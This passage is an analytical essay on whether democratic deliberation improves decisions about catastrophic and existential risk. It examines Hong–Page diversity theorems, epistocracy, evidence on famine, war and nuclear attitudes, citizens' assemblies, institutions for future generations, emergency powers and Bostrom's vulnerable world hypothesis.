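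However, the mixed team includes Solver 1, and its rival is ten copies of Solver 1. The mathematician Abigail Thompson had made this her main criticism nine years earlier, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* She represents six solvers by the faces of a die. Rolling it fifty times almost certainly produces a team that contains all six. Rolling it 10,000 times and keeping the best fifty solvers almost certainly produces fifty copies of the single best one. The conditions guarantee that all six together always succeed and that the best one sometimes fails, so the conclusion follows immediately. People do not behave like copies of an algorithm. Thompson observes that ten painters will divide up a house instead of all painting the same wall, as ten copies of one algorithm would.

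Thompson also found that the original theorem was false as stated, because it needs the further condition that no two answers have the same score. When she reran the simulation, teams with the maximum diversity by Hong and Page's measure did worse than the median of 200 random teams. She concluded that the simulation demonstrates the benefits of randomness, which computer scientists already knew about.

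Page replied in 2015 that the missing condition was easy to supply, and in 2017 Daniel Kuehn argued that Thompson's other objections do little to undermine how political theorists use the result. Grim and colleagues also reject Thompson's view that randomness explains the simulation's results, because some diverse groups regularly beat random ones. They consider the simulation sound within its limits.

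Their own objection weakens the case for democracy more. On a random landscape, a solver's success on one problem does not predict its success on the next, so the "best" solvers are just the luckiest. Real experts can use what they learned on one problem to solve others like it. When Grim and colleagues smoothed the landscapes, so that neighbouring points had similar heights and ability carried over from one problem to the next, teams of experts typically beat the more diverse teams. The winner also depended on how the members worked together and how many methods were available. Reijula and Kuorikoski went further in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, concluding that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that Hong and Page's models give no reliable evidence of when.

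Whether a diverse group would make better decisions about catastrophic risk may depend on the task. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* summarises earlier research in which diversity mattered more for estimating quantities and ability more for difficult technical problems. This suggests that a diverse group might help to estimate the chance of a pandemic but should not design the vaccine. Cremer and Kemp leave out this distinction when they state that gains from diversity "trump" gains from individual accuracy.

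### From a team to a whole electorate

Landemore builds a case for democracy on Hong and Page's work. *Democracy Isn't That Smart (But We Can Make It Smarter)* (2016) quotes her claim that democracy is likely to decide better than any alternative, including "a council of experts or a benevolent dictator". She reasons that nobody can foresee which problems a country will face or, therefore, select the right experts in advance, so the easiest way to get the necessary variety of thinking is to include everyone. In *Democratic Reason*, an early paper, she concluded that "more is bound to be smarter", other things being equal.

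Romaniega replies that other things are not equal, since adding people changes the group's average ability as well as its diversity. If uncertainty about future problems is a reason to want diversity, it is also a reason to want competence. He offers a rival theorem in which members can disagree and a disagreement ends the discussion. Under those assumptions, a very diverse group with one member who makes one answer worse does worse than a less diverse group whose members never make an answer worse. He uses the theorem to show how much such conclusions depend on their assumptions, and doesn't think it describes society any better than Hong and Page's does.

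The theorem assumes that everyone ranks the answers identically. This is a particular problem for Cremer and Kemp, who want the public involved largely because people disagree about which futures are good. The assumption is reasonable for a factual question, such as which laboratory design is least likely to leak a virus. But people share no common scale for judging whether a comfortable society without new technology would be a catastrophe, so a group cannot score better than its members on that question. The theorem's assumptions also imply that a team always ends in unanimity, whereas Landemore herself says that deliberation rarely does. The case for letting the public decide questions of value therefore has to rest on the right of the people affected to choose.

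### Averages and the best guesser

Hong and Page have another result, often called the diversity prediction theorem, which concerns estimates. It is an identity, so it holds for any set of numbers:

squared error of the average = average squared error − spread

The spread is the average squared distance of the estimates from their own mean. The identity holds because each person's error is the sum of two differences, one between the estimate and the group's mean and one between that mean and the truth. Squaring the sum produces a cross term, which averages to zero over the group because the differences from the mean add up to zero.

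Suppose that the true value is 20 and three people guess 10, 20 and 45. Their average is 25, which has a squared error of 25. The individual squared errors are 100, 0 and 625, with an average of 241.67. The squared distances from 25 are 225, 25 and 400, with an average of 216.67. The difference between these two averages is 25, which equals the squared error of the average guess, consistent with the identity.

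The group beats two of its three members, and its error is about a tenth of the average member's. But the person who guessed 20 was exactly right. The identity guarantees only that the average estimate is at least as good as a typical member's. That is still useful when nobody knows in advance who the best guesser is, as is often the case with extinction, because no forecaster has a record of predicting extinctions correctly.

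The equation does not imply that more diversity makes a group more accurate. Landemore wrote that one extra unit of diversity reduces the group's error as much as one extra unit of ability. That would be true if the spread could change while the average error stayed the same, but both depend on the same guesses. If the guess of 45 becomes 75, the spread rises from 216.67 to 816.67, but the average guess moves to 35 and its squared error rises from 25 to 225. If the guess of 45 becomes 30, the spread falls to 66.67 and the average guess is exactly right. Romaniega accuses Page of making a similar mistake in a lecture, but notes that Page warned in a later book against choosing a team simply for its diversity.

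Averaging doesn't correct a mistake that everyone shares. If the three people guess 10, 11 and 12, the average of 11 is hardly better than any single guess. A public that had never thought about engineered pandemics might share a mistake about them, and so might a field whose members had all read the same few books.

### Should the well informed have more power?

Jason Brennan, a political philosopher at Georgetown University, thinks that ignorance weakens the electorate's right to rule. In *Against Democracy* (2016) he argues that citizens can fairly object to laws made by people who don't know what the laws will do, just as a defendant could object to a jury that had ignored the evidence. He proposes that countries consider epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable, for example by giving extra votes to people who pass a test of political knowledge. His argument also challenges the comparison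 with informed consent, because a voter's ignorance harms other people as well as the voter.

He need not defend rule by a tiny elite. Bleeding Heart Libertarians (2016), a blog associated with Brennan, accepted that democracy is better than oligarchy but asked whether the rule of all is better than the rule of "the many but not quite all". If a country of 200 million voters excluded the least informed 5%, the remaining 190 million would presumably still have nearly all of the electorate's ways of thinking. Cognitive diversity alone therefore gives little reason to include the other 10 million.

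Brennan's critics doubt that anyone could identify the right people. *Against Epistocracy* objects that he never shows that experts would avoid errors as damaging as those of voters, since politically knowledgeable people tend to be more dogmatic and social scientists disagree with one another. *The promise and peril of epistocracy* (2019) concludes that we may lack the knowledge to make epistocracy work. *No-Bullshit Democracy* (2023), a Crooked Timber reply to Brennan and the economist Bryan Caplan, argues that experts, its writers included, can be as eager as anyone to seize on ideologically convenient ideas.

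These replies are especially strong for catastrophic risk. Specialists and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament disagreed widely about the chance of extinction, so an examiner would have to decide which group was right before marking an exam on the subject. An exam could fairly test basic facts, such as which countries have nuclear weapons, but knowing those facts does not show that someone can judge the danger.

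### Do democracies avoid disasters?

Cremer and Kemp also see democracy as a safety mechanism. They think it extremely unlikely that ordinary citizens would agree to sacrifice a billion living people for a tiny increase in the chance of a technological utopia. Voters also have a selfish reason to reject policies that might kill them. Cremer and Kemp cite research on famine, war and women's suffrage as evidence.

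The famine claim comes from the economist Amartya Sen, who wrote that "there has never been a famine in a functioning multiparty democracy". *Democracies and Famines* (2016) explains that Sen thinks a free press raises the alarm, opposition parties criticise delay, and voters can remove a government that lets people starve. In *Institutions, Famine and Inequality*, Burchi and Tridico ran regressions on a group of emerging and developing countries and found that democracies were better at preventing famine but had no significant advantage in reducing income inequality.

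The World Peace Foundation's *Famine in the Dark* names Dan Banik and Olivier Rubin among the scholars who challenged and refined Sen's claim, often by studying India after independence. Rubin also pointed to deaths from hunger under elected governments in Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005. A defender of Sen can say that these democracies were not functioning properly, but no evidence could refute the claim if every failure counts as proof of malfunction. Plümper and Neumayer (2007) argue in *Famine mortality, rational political inactivity, and international food aid* that even a democratic government may gain politically by doing nothing, for instance when the starving are a small minority. They still expect fewer deaths in democracies than in autocracies.

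Sen himself recognised that newspapers report famines but seldom put chronic hunger on the front page, a limit that matters for slower disasters. In 1989 he and Jean Drèze compared India with China, where the famine of 1958–61 killed about 30 million people. India had avoided any such famine since independence, but its ordinary death rate was so much higher than China's that about as many extra people died in India every eight years as had died in China's famine.

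Elections deter governments because voters can punish them afterwards, which they could not do after an extinction. Democracies would have to prevent one, and their record on prevention is weaker. The political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra studied American spending on natural disasters and found that voters rewarded the president's party for relief but not for preparedness, although a dollar spent on preparedness saved about fifteen dollars in later damage.

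The evidence on war is statistically stronger but covers less. Researchers typically compare how often democratic and other pairs of states fight, using every pair in every year and allowing for distance, alliances, trade and relative power. Democratic pairs fight much less. Kosuke Imai and James Lo calculated in 2021 that an unmeasured factor could explain this away only if it were 47 times as common among democratic pairs as among others. Erik Gartzke has argued that economic development, open financial markets and similar interests explain the peace between democracies, and the 2013 review that Cremer and Kemp cite was partly a reply to such challenges.

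Research finds that democracies rarely fight each other, but it is far more doubtful that they fight less overall. Cremer and Kemp's statement that democracies make war less likely is therefore broader than the best evidence for it. The finding offers little comfort about a nuclear war between the United States and Russia or China.

Cremer and Kemp cite a 2020 study of women's suffrage by Joslyn Barnhart, Robert Trager, Elizabeth Saunders and Allan Dafoe. The study combined survey experiments, in which women were on average less willing than men to support force, with historical data on conflicts between states. Countries where women could vote were more peaceful, especially towards one another, and the researchers concluded that women's votes are essential to the democratic peace. The main difficulty is that many countries gave women the vote around the two world wars, and after 1945 alliances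 and nuclear weapons also changed how often states fought. Even if the effect is real, it is poor evidence that diverse groups reason better, because new voters may have changed policy by wanting different things.

### What would the public do with nuclear weapons?

Cremer and Kemp say that citizens are often more averse to risk than their governments, and surveys show little public support for using nuclear weapons. One of their sources discusses a Red Cross survey of more than 16,000 people aged 20 to 35 in 16 countries, published in 2020. In it, 84% said using nuclear weapons in war is never acceptable.

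People answer differently when refusing has a downside. In 2013 Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to imagine that al-Qaeda was building a nuclear bomb in a remote laboratory and that the United States could destroy it with conventional or nuclear weapons. When both had a 90% chance of success, about 19% preferred the nuclear strike. Support for the nuclear strike rose to about 39% when the conventional strike's chance of success fell to 70%, and to slightly over half when it fell to 45%.

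Sagan and Valentino tested a harsher choice in a 2017 study. Their participants read about a war with Iran in which an invasion would kill 20,000 American soldiers, while a nuclear strike on an Iranian city might end the war. About 56% preferred the strike when it would kill 100,000 civilians, and about 48% when it would kill two million. In both cases, nearly 60% said they would approve if the president ordered the strike. Similarly, a Gallup poll in August 1945 found that 85% of Americans approved of the atomic bombing of Japanese cities.

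Later experiments weaken these results without reversing them. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery repeated the Iran study in 2020 and found that support for the strike fell when they first asked participants about the laws of war. Asking those questions first is a little like democratic deliberation, which a quick survey omits. Reid Pauly studied Cold War games in which American officials and experts acted out nuclear crises, and found that the players were usually reluctant to use nuclear weapons. Officials may behave differently in a real war, but Pauly's evidence does not suggest that the public is more cautious than they are.

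The polls about nuclear war in general are compatible with the experiments, because people may sincerely disapprove of nuclear war and still accept a particular strike presented as a way to save their own soldiers. The real choice would come in a crisis, when leaders would describe the options much as the experimenters did. Cremer and Kemp's example, in which a billion people are sacrificed for a distant utopia, is an easy case for a public veto. The experiments are a harder test of public judgment, and about half the participants failed it by accepting the sacrifice of two million foreigners to save 20,000 compatriots.

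### Is caution about AI good judgement?

The American public is cautious about AI. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 64% of American adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, and only 8% said that AI is developing too slowly. The companies and officials who set the pace have made a different choice. If the public decided, AI development would probably slow down, at least in the United States.

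This supports Cremer and Kemp's description of the public as risk-averse, but it doesn't settle whether slower development would be wiser. The question includes no downside to delay, and the nuclear experiments show how much a stated downside can change people's answers. People who answer "too fast" may be thinking of lost jobs or fake videos as easily as extinction. Ipsos also found in its 32-country *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while Europeans and North Americans were more nervous, so a world vote might produce a different answer from an American one.

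Caution can also do harm. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge the complaint that citizens are too afraid of nuclear power. After the accident at Fukushima in 2011, the German government responded to public alarm by closing nuclear plants, and coal replaced much of their output. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha put the cost to society at between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. The comparison with AI is imperfect, since burning coal was a known danger and nobody has shown that a pause in AI would cause comparable harm. Still, wanting to avoid one frightening risk does not mean that people have judged all the risks together well.

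A direct test would compare the public's estimates with those of good forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the public's estimate of the chance of extinction this century depends heavily on how one asks for it. When asked for a percentage, the median American said 5%, which lies between the superforecasters' 1% and the specialists' 6%. When researchers showed people examples of rare events and asked for an answer in the form "1 in so many", the median fell to about 1 in 15 million. A government that wanted its policy on extinction to follow public opinion would have to choose between two figures that differ by a factor of 750,000.

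## How could the public take part, and who would speak for people not yet born?

Cremer and Kemp trust deliberative assemblies more than polls, which record what people think before anyone has shown them the evidence. In these assemblies, citizens, usually chosen by lot, hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. Cremer and Kemp want an assembly to consider each policy before the wider public approves it. Ireland has used both stages. In *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, John and MacAskill credit Ireland's 100-member Citizens' Assembly, set up in 2016, with prompting the referendum that removed the country's constitutional ban on abortion.

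### From the lottery to the law

Cremer and Kemp note that climate assemblies have called for laws against ecocide, the severe destruction of the natural environment. France's Citizens' Convention for the Climate, which President Emmanuel Macron promised after the "yellow vest" protests against a fuel tax, was one of them. Its organisers generated about 255,000 telephone numbers at random and, from the people who agreed to take part, chose 150 who matched the population in sex, age, education, occupation and place of residence. Relying on volunteers can still skew an assembly. When committees of the British Parliament held a climate assembly in 2020, the organisers wrote to 30,000 households and received fewer than 2,000 replies, so they also balanced members' attitudes to climate change.

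The French members met for seven long weekends between October 2019 and June 2020. Their task was to find fair ways of cutting France's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030. They questioned experts and worked in five groups, on housing, transport, food, consumption and work. Lawyers helped them draft their ideas as legislation. The whole convention then voted on each group's proposals and adopted 149.

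Macron had promised to pass the proposals on "without a filter", but he immediately turned down three: a motorway speed limit of 110 km/h, a tax on dividends and a new preamble to the constitution. Ministers and parliament weakened many others. The members wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train took less than four hours, but the climate law of August 2021 set the limit at two and a half hours, which in practice ended three routes. The law also made ecocide a lesser offence than the crime the members had asked for. When the members reconvened in February 2021, they gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for its treatment of their proposals.

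The speed limit shows a problem with Cremer and Kemp's two stages. After months of study, the members accepted a rule that would inconvenience them, but polls found that most French people opposed it, and a referendum would probably have defeated it. Deliberation changes the minds of the people who take part, but the wider public makes the final decision without having heard the same evidence.

A national assembly also leaves out most of the people whom a worldwide risk threatens. The Global Assembly of 2021 tried to include them. Its organisers drew 100 places at random, favouring more populous areas, and asked local groups near each place to recruit several candidates. A second lottery then chose 100 people who resembled the world's population. Such a group has about 18 members each from China and India, and on average fewer than one from Britain. The members met online with interpreters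 and presented a declaration at the UN climate conference in Glasgow that called for laws against ecocide, among other things.

No government had promised to respond to the Global Assembly, so it had even less effect on law than the French convention. Its hundred members were also a small sample of eight billion people. If they were chosen purely by lot, a group that makes up 1% of humanity, or 80 million people, would have a 37% chance of having no member (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37).

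### Warning signs for public debate

Climate change had been a public issue for decades before these assemblies met. Citizens who deliberate about AI have to consider systems that nobody has built yet. Cremer and Whittlestone (2024), in *Artificial Canaries*, first published in 2021, propose that experts identify early warning signs of major changes, so that the public can debate them in time. Jess Whittlestone formerly worked at CSER. The name comes from the canaries that warned coal miners of bad air. Their method has three steps:

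1. **Collect milestones.** The organisers choose an event, such as the arrival of AI that can manipulate elections, and ask experts what would have to happen first. They ask each expert about familiar ground. A machine-learning researcher describes the limits of present methods, for example, and a psychologist describes human abilities that machines lack.
2. **Map the connections.** The experts draw a diagram in which an arrow from A to B means that progress on A allows further progress on B. They discuss their disagreements and vote if they cannot settle them.
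3. **Find the canaries.** A canary is a milestone with many outgoing arrows, or one that provides the only route to something important.

Cremer and Whittlestone illustrate this with "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that performs like an average adult on the abilities needed for economically useful work. Cremer had asked 25 experts in several disciplines what prevented machine learning from reaching that level. One of the canaries was the ability to form abstract, separable representations of things, which she and Whittlestone thought would make grammar, mathematical reasoning, new concepts and flexible memory possible. They drew the diagram themselves, without the group discussion that the method requires, so the example does not show whether experts could agree on one.

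When a canary, or early warning sign, appears, citizens would meet experts to discuss the coming applications, and the people most likely to be affected would have a particular claim to take part. For example, social media bots cannot yet manipulate voters well because people notice they are talking to a machine and leave. Progress in language processing would therefore be the canary. Regulators could monitor that research, and citizens could discuss which uses to allow.

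Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge that this plan needs a long enough delay between the warning and the event. ChatGPT was holding fluent conversations with the public by the end of 2022, less than two years after their paper appeared. That delay was short, given that the French convention took 22 months to get from its first meeting to a law. Cremer and Whittlestone also warn that a good map of the route to powerful AI might help researchers get there faster.

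A narrower question can produce a quicker answer. Cremer and Whittlestone praise Taiwan's open consultations on technology policy. In March 2024, Taiwan's digital ministry held one on online fraud, including advertisements that used AI to imitate celebrities. It texted 200,000 random phone numbers and selected about 450 people, who met online in groups of about ten. They favoured making platforms verify advertisers and share liability for victims' losses, and parliament passed a law with such provisions that July. But the scams were already common, so the participants did not have to imagine the harm.

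### Who speaks for the unborn?

In the 2021 dispute, Hudson complained that *Democratising Risk* did not mention the difficulty of including future generations in democracy. Cremer and Kemp expect voters to reject policies that might kill them, but this protects later generations only while their interests coincide with ours. Suppose a tax would prevent a disaster in 150 years. The voters would all pay it, but none would live to benefit. IDS, a development research institute in Sussex, points out that only adults alive today have a voice in deliberation, so deliberation does not remove the problem.

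In 2017 Yoshio Kamijo and colleagues in Japan published an experiment in which groups of three chose between taking more money for themselves and leaving more for later groups. Only 28% of groups left more. When the experimenters asked one member to speak for the later groups, the share rose to 60%. The sums were small, but the result suggests that asking someone to represent future generations can change a group's decision.

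Three Cambridge researchers, Jones, O'Brien and Ryan (2024), compared six public bodies that have represented future generations in some way, to find out which designs Britain could copy. Their research, *Representation of Future Generations in United Kingdom Policy-Making*, was first published in 2018.

| Body | Founded | Main powers | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland: Committee for the Future | 1993 | 17 members of parliament give advice and answer the government's reports on the future | Still at work |
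| Israel: Commission for Future Generations | 2001 | Could propose bills and, in effect, block them | Parliament let it lapse in 2006 |
| Scotland: Futures Forum | 2005 | Research and public events | Still at work |
| Hungary: Commissioner for Future Generations | 2008 | Could investigate complaints about the environment and go to court | Lost most of its powers by 2012 |
| Singapore: Centre for Strategic Futures | 2009 | Advice and training inside the prime minister's office | Still at work |
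| Wales: Future Generations Commissioner | 2016 | Reviews public bodies and makes recommendations | Still at work |

Of the two bodies with the strongest powers, Israel's lasted about five years and Hungary's kept its powers for at most four. Jones and colleagues see a dilemma, because politicians abolish institutions strong enough to protect future generations but tolerate weak ones. Six cases cannot prove this, and each failure had other causes. The Hungarian office lost its powers when a new government rewrote the whole constitution, and Israel's parliament cited its commission's cost as well as the commission's interference in parliament's work. Governments also abolish weak bodies, as Britain's did in 2010 with its Sustainable Development Commission, which could only advise and criticise.

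They therefore recommend modest steps for Britain. Ministers would have to describe the long-term risks of each bill, and a joint committee of both houses of Parliament would eventually check bills against the interests of future generations, as another joint committee already does for human rights. They also recommend giving any new institution an explicit duty to consider existential risks from technology, because most of the six focused on the environment or on general forecasting. They reject the philosopher Rupert Read's proposal for a third house of Parliament, chosen by lot and able to veto laws, because institutions with vetoes had not lasted.

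### A group in Parliament and a commissioner in Wales

Their first recommendation was an all-party parliamentary group, an informal club of parliamentarians from several parties who share an interest. Cambridge students set one up in October 2017 with help from CSER, according to the *APPG for Future Generations impact report 2020 2021*. CSER initially provided the group's secretariat. In the announcement, Martin Rees called future generations "the ultimate unrepresented constituency".

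All-party parliamentary groups (APPGs) have no formal powers or public funding. Sam Hilton, who ran the secretariat of the one for future generations from 2019 to early 2021, reviewed the group's record under the name weeatquince (2025), in *APPG for Future Generations past impact review and personal retrospective*. The group began that period with about £30,000, and its membership grew from 23 parliamentarians to 100. Hilton's main claim is that the group helped bring about a House of Lords committee on extreme risks, after which the government began to assess some risks over five years instead of two. The public list of national risks still omits super-volcanoes and AI.

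Hilton credits the group with half of the work behind these changes and estimates a 67% chance that they would not have happened without it. These are an organiser's own estimates, but he also lowered some earlier ones. He had rated the Scottish government's plan for a future generations commissioner a medium success, then reduced it to low because Scotland still had no commissioner. The group lost its registration in 2024, when its only remaining organiser had to care for her family, and did not return until November 2025.

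The Welsh commissioner has a firmer legal basis. A 2015 Act set seven goals for well-being and required 44 public bodies, including councils and health boards, to pursue them with long-term needs in mind. The commissioner reviews their work and recommends changes. Jones and colleagues call the recommendations binding, but the Act lets a body refuse if it has good reason or prefers another course.

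In 2019 the Welsh government cancelled a motorway around Newport that the first commissioner, Sophie Howe, had opposed, although the planning inspector had supported it. Ministers also thought the road too expensive, so it is hard to tell how much Howe influenced the decision. The same year, a High Court judge refused to let campaigners use the Act to challenge a school closure, calling the Act's main duty "deliberately vague, general and aspirational".

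Wales shows that an office for future generations can survive and affect ordinary decisions. Its example is less informative about extinction, because the Welsh government doesn't control nuclear weapons or most AI policy. CUSP's *Protecting the Interests of Future Generations* proposes a commissioner for the whole United Kingdom, perhaps reporting directly to the prime minister, and discusses whether the office should investigate individual complaints, as Hungary's did, or concentrate on policy.

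### What longtermists would build

Despite the dispute over longtermism, Tyler John and William MacAskill want some of the same things as Cremer and Kemp. They propose permanent "futures assemblies" of 50 to 250 citizens chosen by lot. Members would serve for about two years on a salary like a legislator's, call their own experts and give advice that the government need not follow. John and MacAskill also want independent research institutes inside government and "posterity impact statements" on laws with long-lasting effects. These statements would have no time limit and would count distant harms as much as near ones, whereas the *Well-being of Future Generations Bill* introduced in the House of Lords asked public bodies to look at least 25 years ahead.

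The main difference is that Cremer and Kemp's citizens would be asked to decide which risks they themselves find acceptable, while John and MacAskill's would be asked to speak for the unborn. Those speaking for the unborn would still have to decide what the unborn would want. Someone who thinks a good future is a large one and someone who thinks it is a modest and equal one could both claim to represent them, and no future person can correct either.

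John and MacAskill propose an upper house of parliament to represent future generations. Its members would largely be chosen by lot, and every law would need the house's consent. Members' pensions would depend on how well their decisions had turned out, perhaps as judged by the house's later members. The proposal is close to Read's. John and MacAskill accept that such vetoes have not lasted so far, so they offer the house as a goal for later decades or centuries.

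The pensions would work better for roads or public debt than for rare catastrophes. Suppose one house cuts the chance of a terrible pandemic over fifty years from 2% to 1%, and another does nothing. The pandemic probably does not happen in either case, so their successors see the same result and have little reason to reward one house more than the other. Human extinction would leave no successors to withhold the pension.

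### Cost, secrecy, speed and the agenda

The French convention cost about €5.4 million, or €36,000 per member. That is tiny beside the $400 billion package of protective measures that Shulman and Thornley recommend, so cost is a poor reason to refuse an assembly on a major risk, though it counts more against holding one on every recommendation scholars make. Public attention is also scarce, which is one reason to use canaries to choose the subjects.

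Secrecy is a harder problem. In a 2021 post, Cremer asked effective altruists to "stop classifying everything as info hazards", meaning information that could help someone do harm. One commenter replied that some information, such as which biological weapons are most likely to work, should not circulate. Citizens could often make decisions without such information. For example, an assembly could decide whether laboratories should make viruses more infectious without learning how to do it. But sometimes the evidence that a danger exists is itself secret. A few members would then need security clearance, and the others would have to trust them.

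No assembly could meet during a nuclear crisis or in the first days of a pandemic, but citizens could debate the rules for such emergencies in advance, including who may use exceptional powers and when those powers end. They would need expert help, and whoever picks the experts can influence the outcome. To address this, John and MacAskill propose letting assembly members call witnesses themselves.

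Whoever chooses the question may have even more influence. The French government fixed the 40% target, so the convention could propose ways to reach it but not replace it. Cremer and Whittlestone suggest that AI companies could run deliberations too, but they distinguish real participation from consultations that merely legitimise a technology already planned. A company could easily ask the public how to release a new model without asking whether to release it. Cremer and Whittlestone also suggest that citizens might choose the first concerns for experts to investigate, and John and MacAskill would let futures assemblies set their own agenda.

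## Could research on extinction risk justify authoritarian measures or dangerous technology?

Governments that act on a warning of catastrophe can do harm even when the warning is correct. Climate researchers call this "response risk", and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change assesses it alongside hazard, vulnerability and exposure. For example, aircraft could cool the Earth by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. The spraying might do little direct harm, but if a nuclear war interrupted it for several years, the warming it had masked would arrive very quickly.

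Cremer and Kemp think that existential-risk research could make a catastrophe more likely. Fear of extinction could help politicians seize exceptional powers, and hope for a technological utopia could encourage people to build inventions that threaten everyone. When they republished their paper in 2024, they added that the field "currently poses a high level of 'response risk'".

### The Stomp Reflex

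In *The 'Stomp Reflex'*, a BBC article, Kemp (2021) gave this name to governments' habit of strengthening the people at the top and curtailing everyone else's freedom in a crisis. He thinks the habit rests on a mistaken fear of the public. Disaster researchers find that crowds rarely panic and that neighbours usually help one another. But officials are prone to "elite panic", for instance when they send troops into a stricken area to control people who are behaving well.

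Emergency powers do not always lead to abuse. The Roman Senate appointed dictators 95 times in about 300 years, gave them command of the army for up to six months but kept control of the budget, and rarely regretted it until the Republic's last decades. Hitler's emergency lasted all twelve years of his rule. Kemp counts about 30 countries under some form of emergency in 1978, 70 in 1986 and 124 that declared one over Covid-19 in 2020. The last figure mostly reflects a real pandemic. He also notes that the United States had 32 national emergencies in force in February 2020, but most of these are the legal basis for economic sanctions and hardly affect Americans' daily lives.

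Kemp says that lockdowns saved millions of lives and that governments can impose them openly and democratically, but he objects to the use of soldiers, surveillance and censorship. He cites a review of Covid-19 measures that ranked police and army interventions, surveillance and the activation of an emergency response among the seven least effective of twenty. His model is Taiwan, where a health official acted on a warning posted on an online discussion board, and volunteer programmers built apps that showed which pharmacies had masks. But Taiwan also tracked the phones of people in quarantine and fined those who left home, so its success is poor evidence that a government can do without surveillance. It better supports the view that surveillance does less damage when it has a narrow purpose and the public can watch how officials use it.

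### Disasters, terrorism and the bomb

Cremer and Kemp cite a study by the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt as evidence that emergency powers make a crisis worse. The study covered 122 countries between 1990 and 2011, in years when a natural disaster affected at least one inhabitant in a thousand. Bjørnskov and Voigt scored each constitution on how easily the government can declare an emergency and on the powers it gains by doing so, using three features for each. They then compared death tolls, controlling for the number of people affected, national income, population, region and form of government. More people died where the constitution granted more powers, and the power to suspend rights accounted for most of the difference. How easily a government could declare an emergency had no clear effect overall.

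Cremer and Kemp report that deaths rose with the number of emergency provisions a government *used*, but the study they cite measured the powers written into constitutions. It found no significant difference between governments that declared an emergency and those that did not. If using the powers caused the deaths, the effect should have been larger where leaders used them. Constitutions also seldom change, so the study mostly compares countries with one another, and countries that let leaders suspend rights may have other faults that the statistics miss, such as corrupt building inspectors. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024) reported the same pattern in *The Effectiveness of Emergency Constitutions after Natural Disasters*. These findings are good evidence against the idea that broad powers save lives, but weaker evidence that they cause deaths.

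Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022), in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, identified 115 of 853 emergency declarations as unlawful, or about 13%, and found autocracies more likely than democracies to break their constitutions. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026), in *Covid and the Constitution*, found the reverse during the pandemic, when unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely among democracies. They were also more likely in countries with a better rule of law. Perhaps a strict legal order gives a hurried government more rules to break, but democracy still did not reliably keep leaders within the law.

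The USA Patriot Act is a better example of the Stomp Reflex, though Cremer and Kemp get some of the details wrong. It became law 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It allowed the government to detain foreigners suspected of terrorism, potentially without limit, but officials first used that power in 2019. They used older laws to hold the hundreds of immigrants arrested after the attacks. PRISM, the surveillance programme that Cremer and Kemp mention, rested on a separate law of 2008. The Patriot Act was the legal basis for another programme, in which the National Security Agency collected records of Americans' telephone calls in bulk. An official oversight board reported in 2014 that it had found no case in which those records made a concrete difference to an investigation of a threat to the United States. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015, but only because Edward Snowden,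 a contractor, had leaked secret documents in 2013 that exposed it.

Cremer and Kemp's other American example is the president's power to launch nuclear weapons without anyone else's agreement, which Elaine Scarry, a professor of English at Harvard, calls "thermonuclear monarchy". The power began as a restraint on the military. After the destruction of Nagasaki, Harry Truman ordered it to drop no more atomic bombs without his approval. Once missiles could travel between continents in about half an hour, nobody could expect Congress to debate a reply to an attack. That reason does not apply to a first strike, which need not be so hurried, yet the president can still order one alone. Members of Congress have repeatedly proposed requiring a declaration of war before the president uses nuclear weapons first, but none of their bills has passed.

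### The vulnerable world

Cremer and Kemp worry that ideas about extinction are especially open to securitisation, which means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that measures outside normal politics seem justified. Their main example is Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

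Bostrom imagines that the physicist Leo Szilard had discovered in the 1930s that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a metal object and two sheets of glass. Governments might close physics departments, but other scientists would work out the secret, and if governments confiscated glass and batteries, people would hide some. Sooner or later a few people would destroy cities out of hatred, greed or curiosity.

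Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, some set of inventions will make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably prevent secret crimes, no institution can make states cooperate when their vital interests conflict, and people have a wide range of motives. Bostrom thinks a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or world output falling by more than half for over a decade. Such inventions could therefore cause a global catastrophe without causing an existential one.

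| Vulnerability | Imagined example | What might protect civilisation |
|---|---|---|
| "Easy nukes" | Anyone can make a weapon that destroys a city | Constant surveillance and preventive policing |
| "Safe first strike" | A state can destroy its rivals without suffering retaliation | Global governance |
| "Worse global warming" | Small, profitable actions by many people add up to a disaster | Global governance that makes every state enforce limits |
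| "Surprising strangelets" | A physics experiment unexpectedly destroys the planet | Caution by whoever could run the experiment first, if others follow |

Bostrom considers changing people's motives instead of watching them, but expects little from it in the case of easy nukes. Suppose that a thousand people want to cause mass destruction, and that the number needed to devastate civilisation is equally likely to lie in any of the ten doublings between one and a thousand. Halving the number of willing people would then prevent devastation only if the number needed lay in the last doubling. Bostrom puts the resulting reduction in risk at about 10%, or about 5% with a million willing people and twenty doublings.

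Bostrom therefore describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that send encrypted recordings to a computer. AI programs flag suspicious activity to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer or send police or a drone. He supposes this might one day cost $140 per person a year. For eight billion people that is about $1.1 trillion, or roughly 1% of the world's output.

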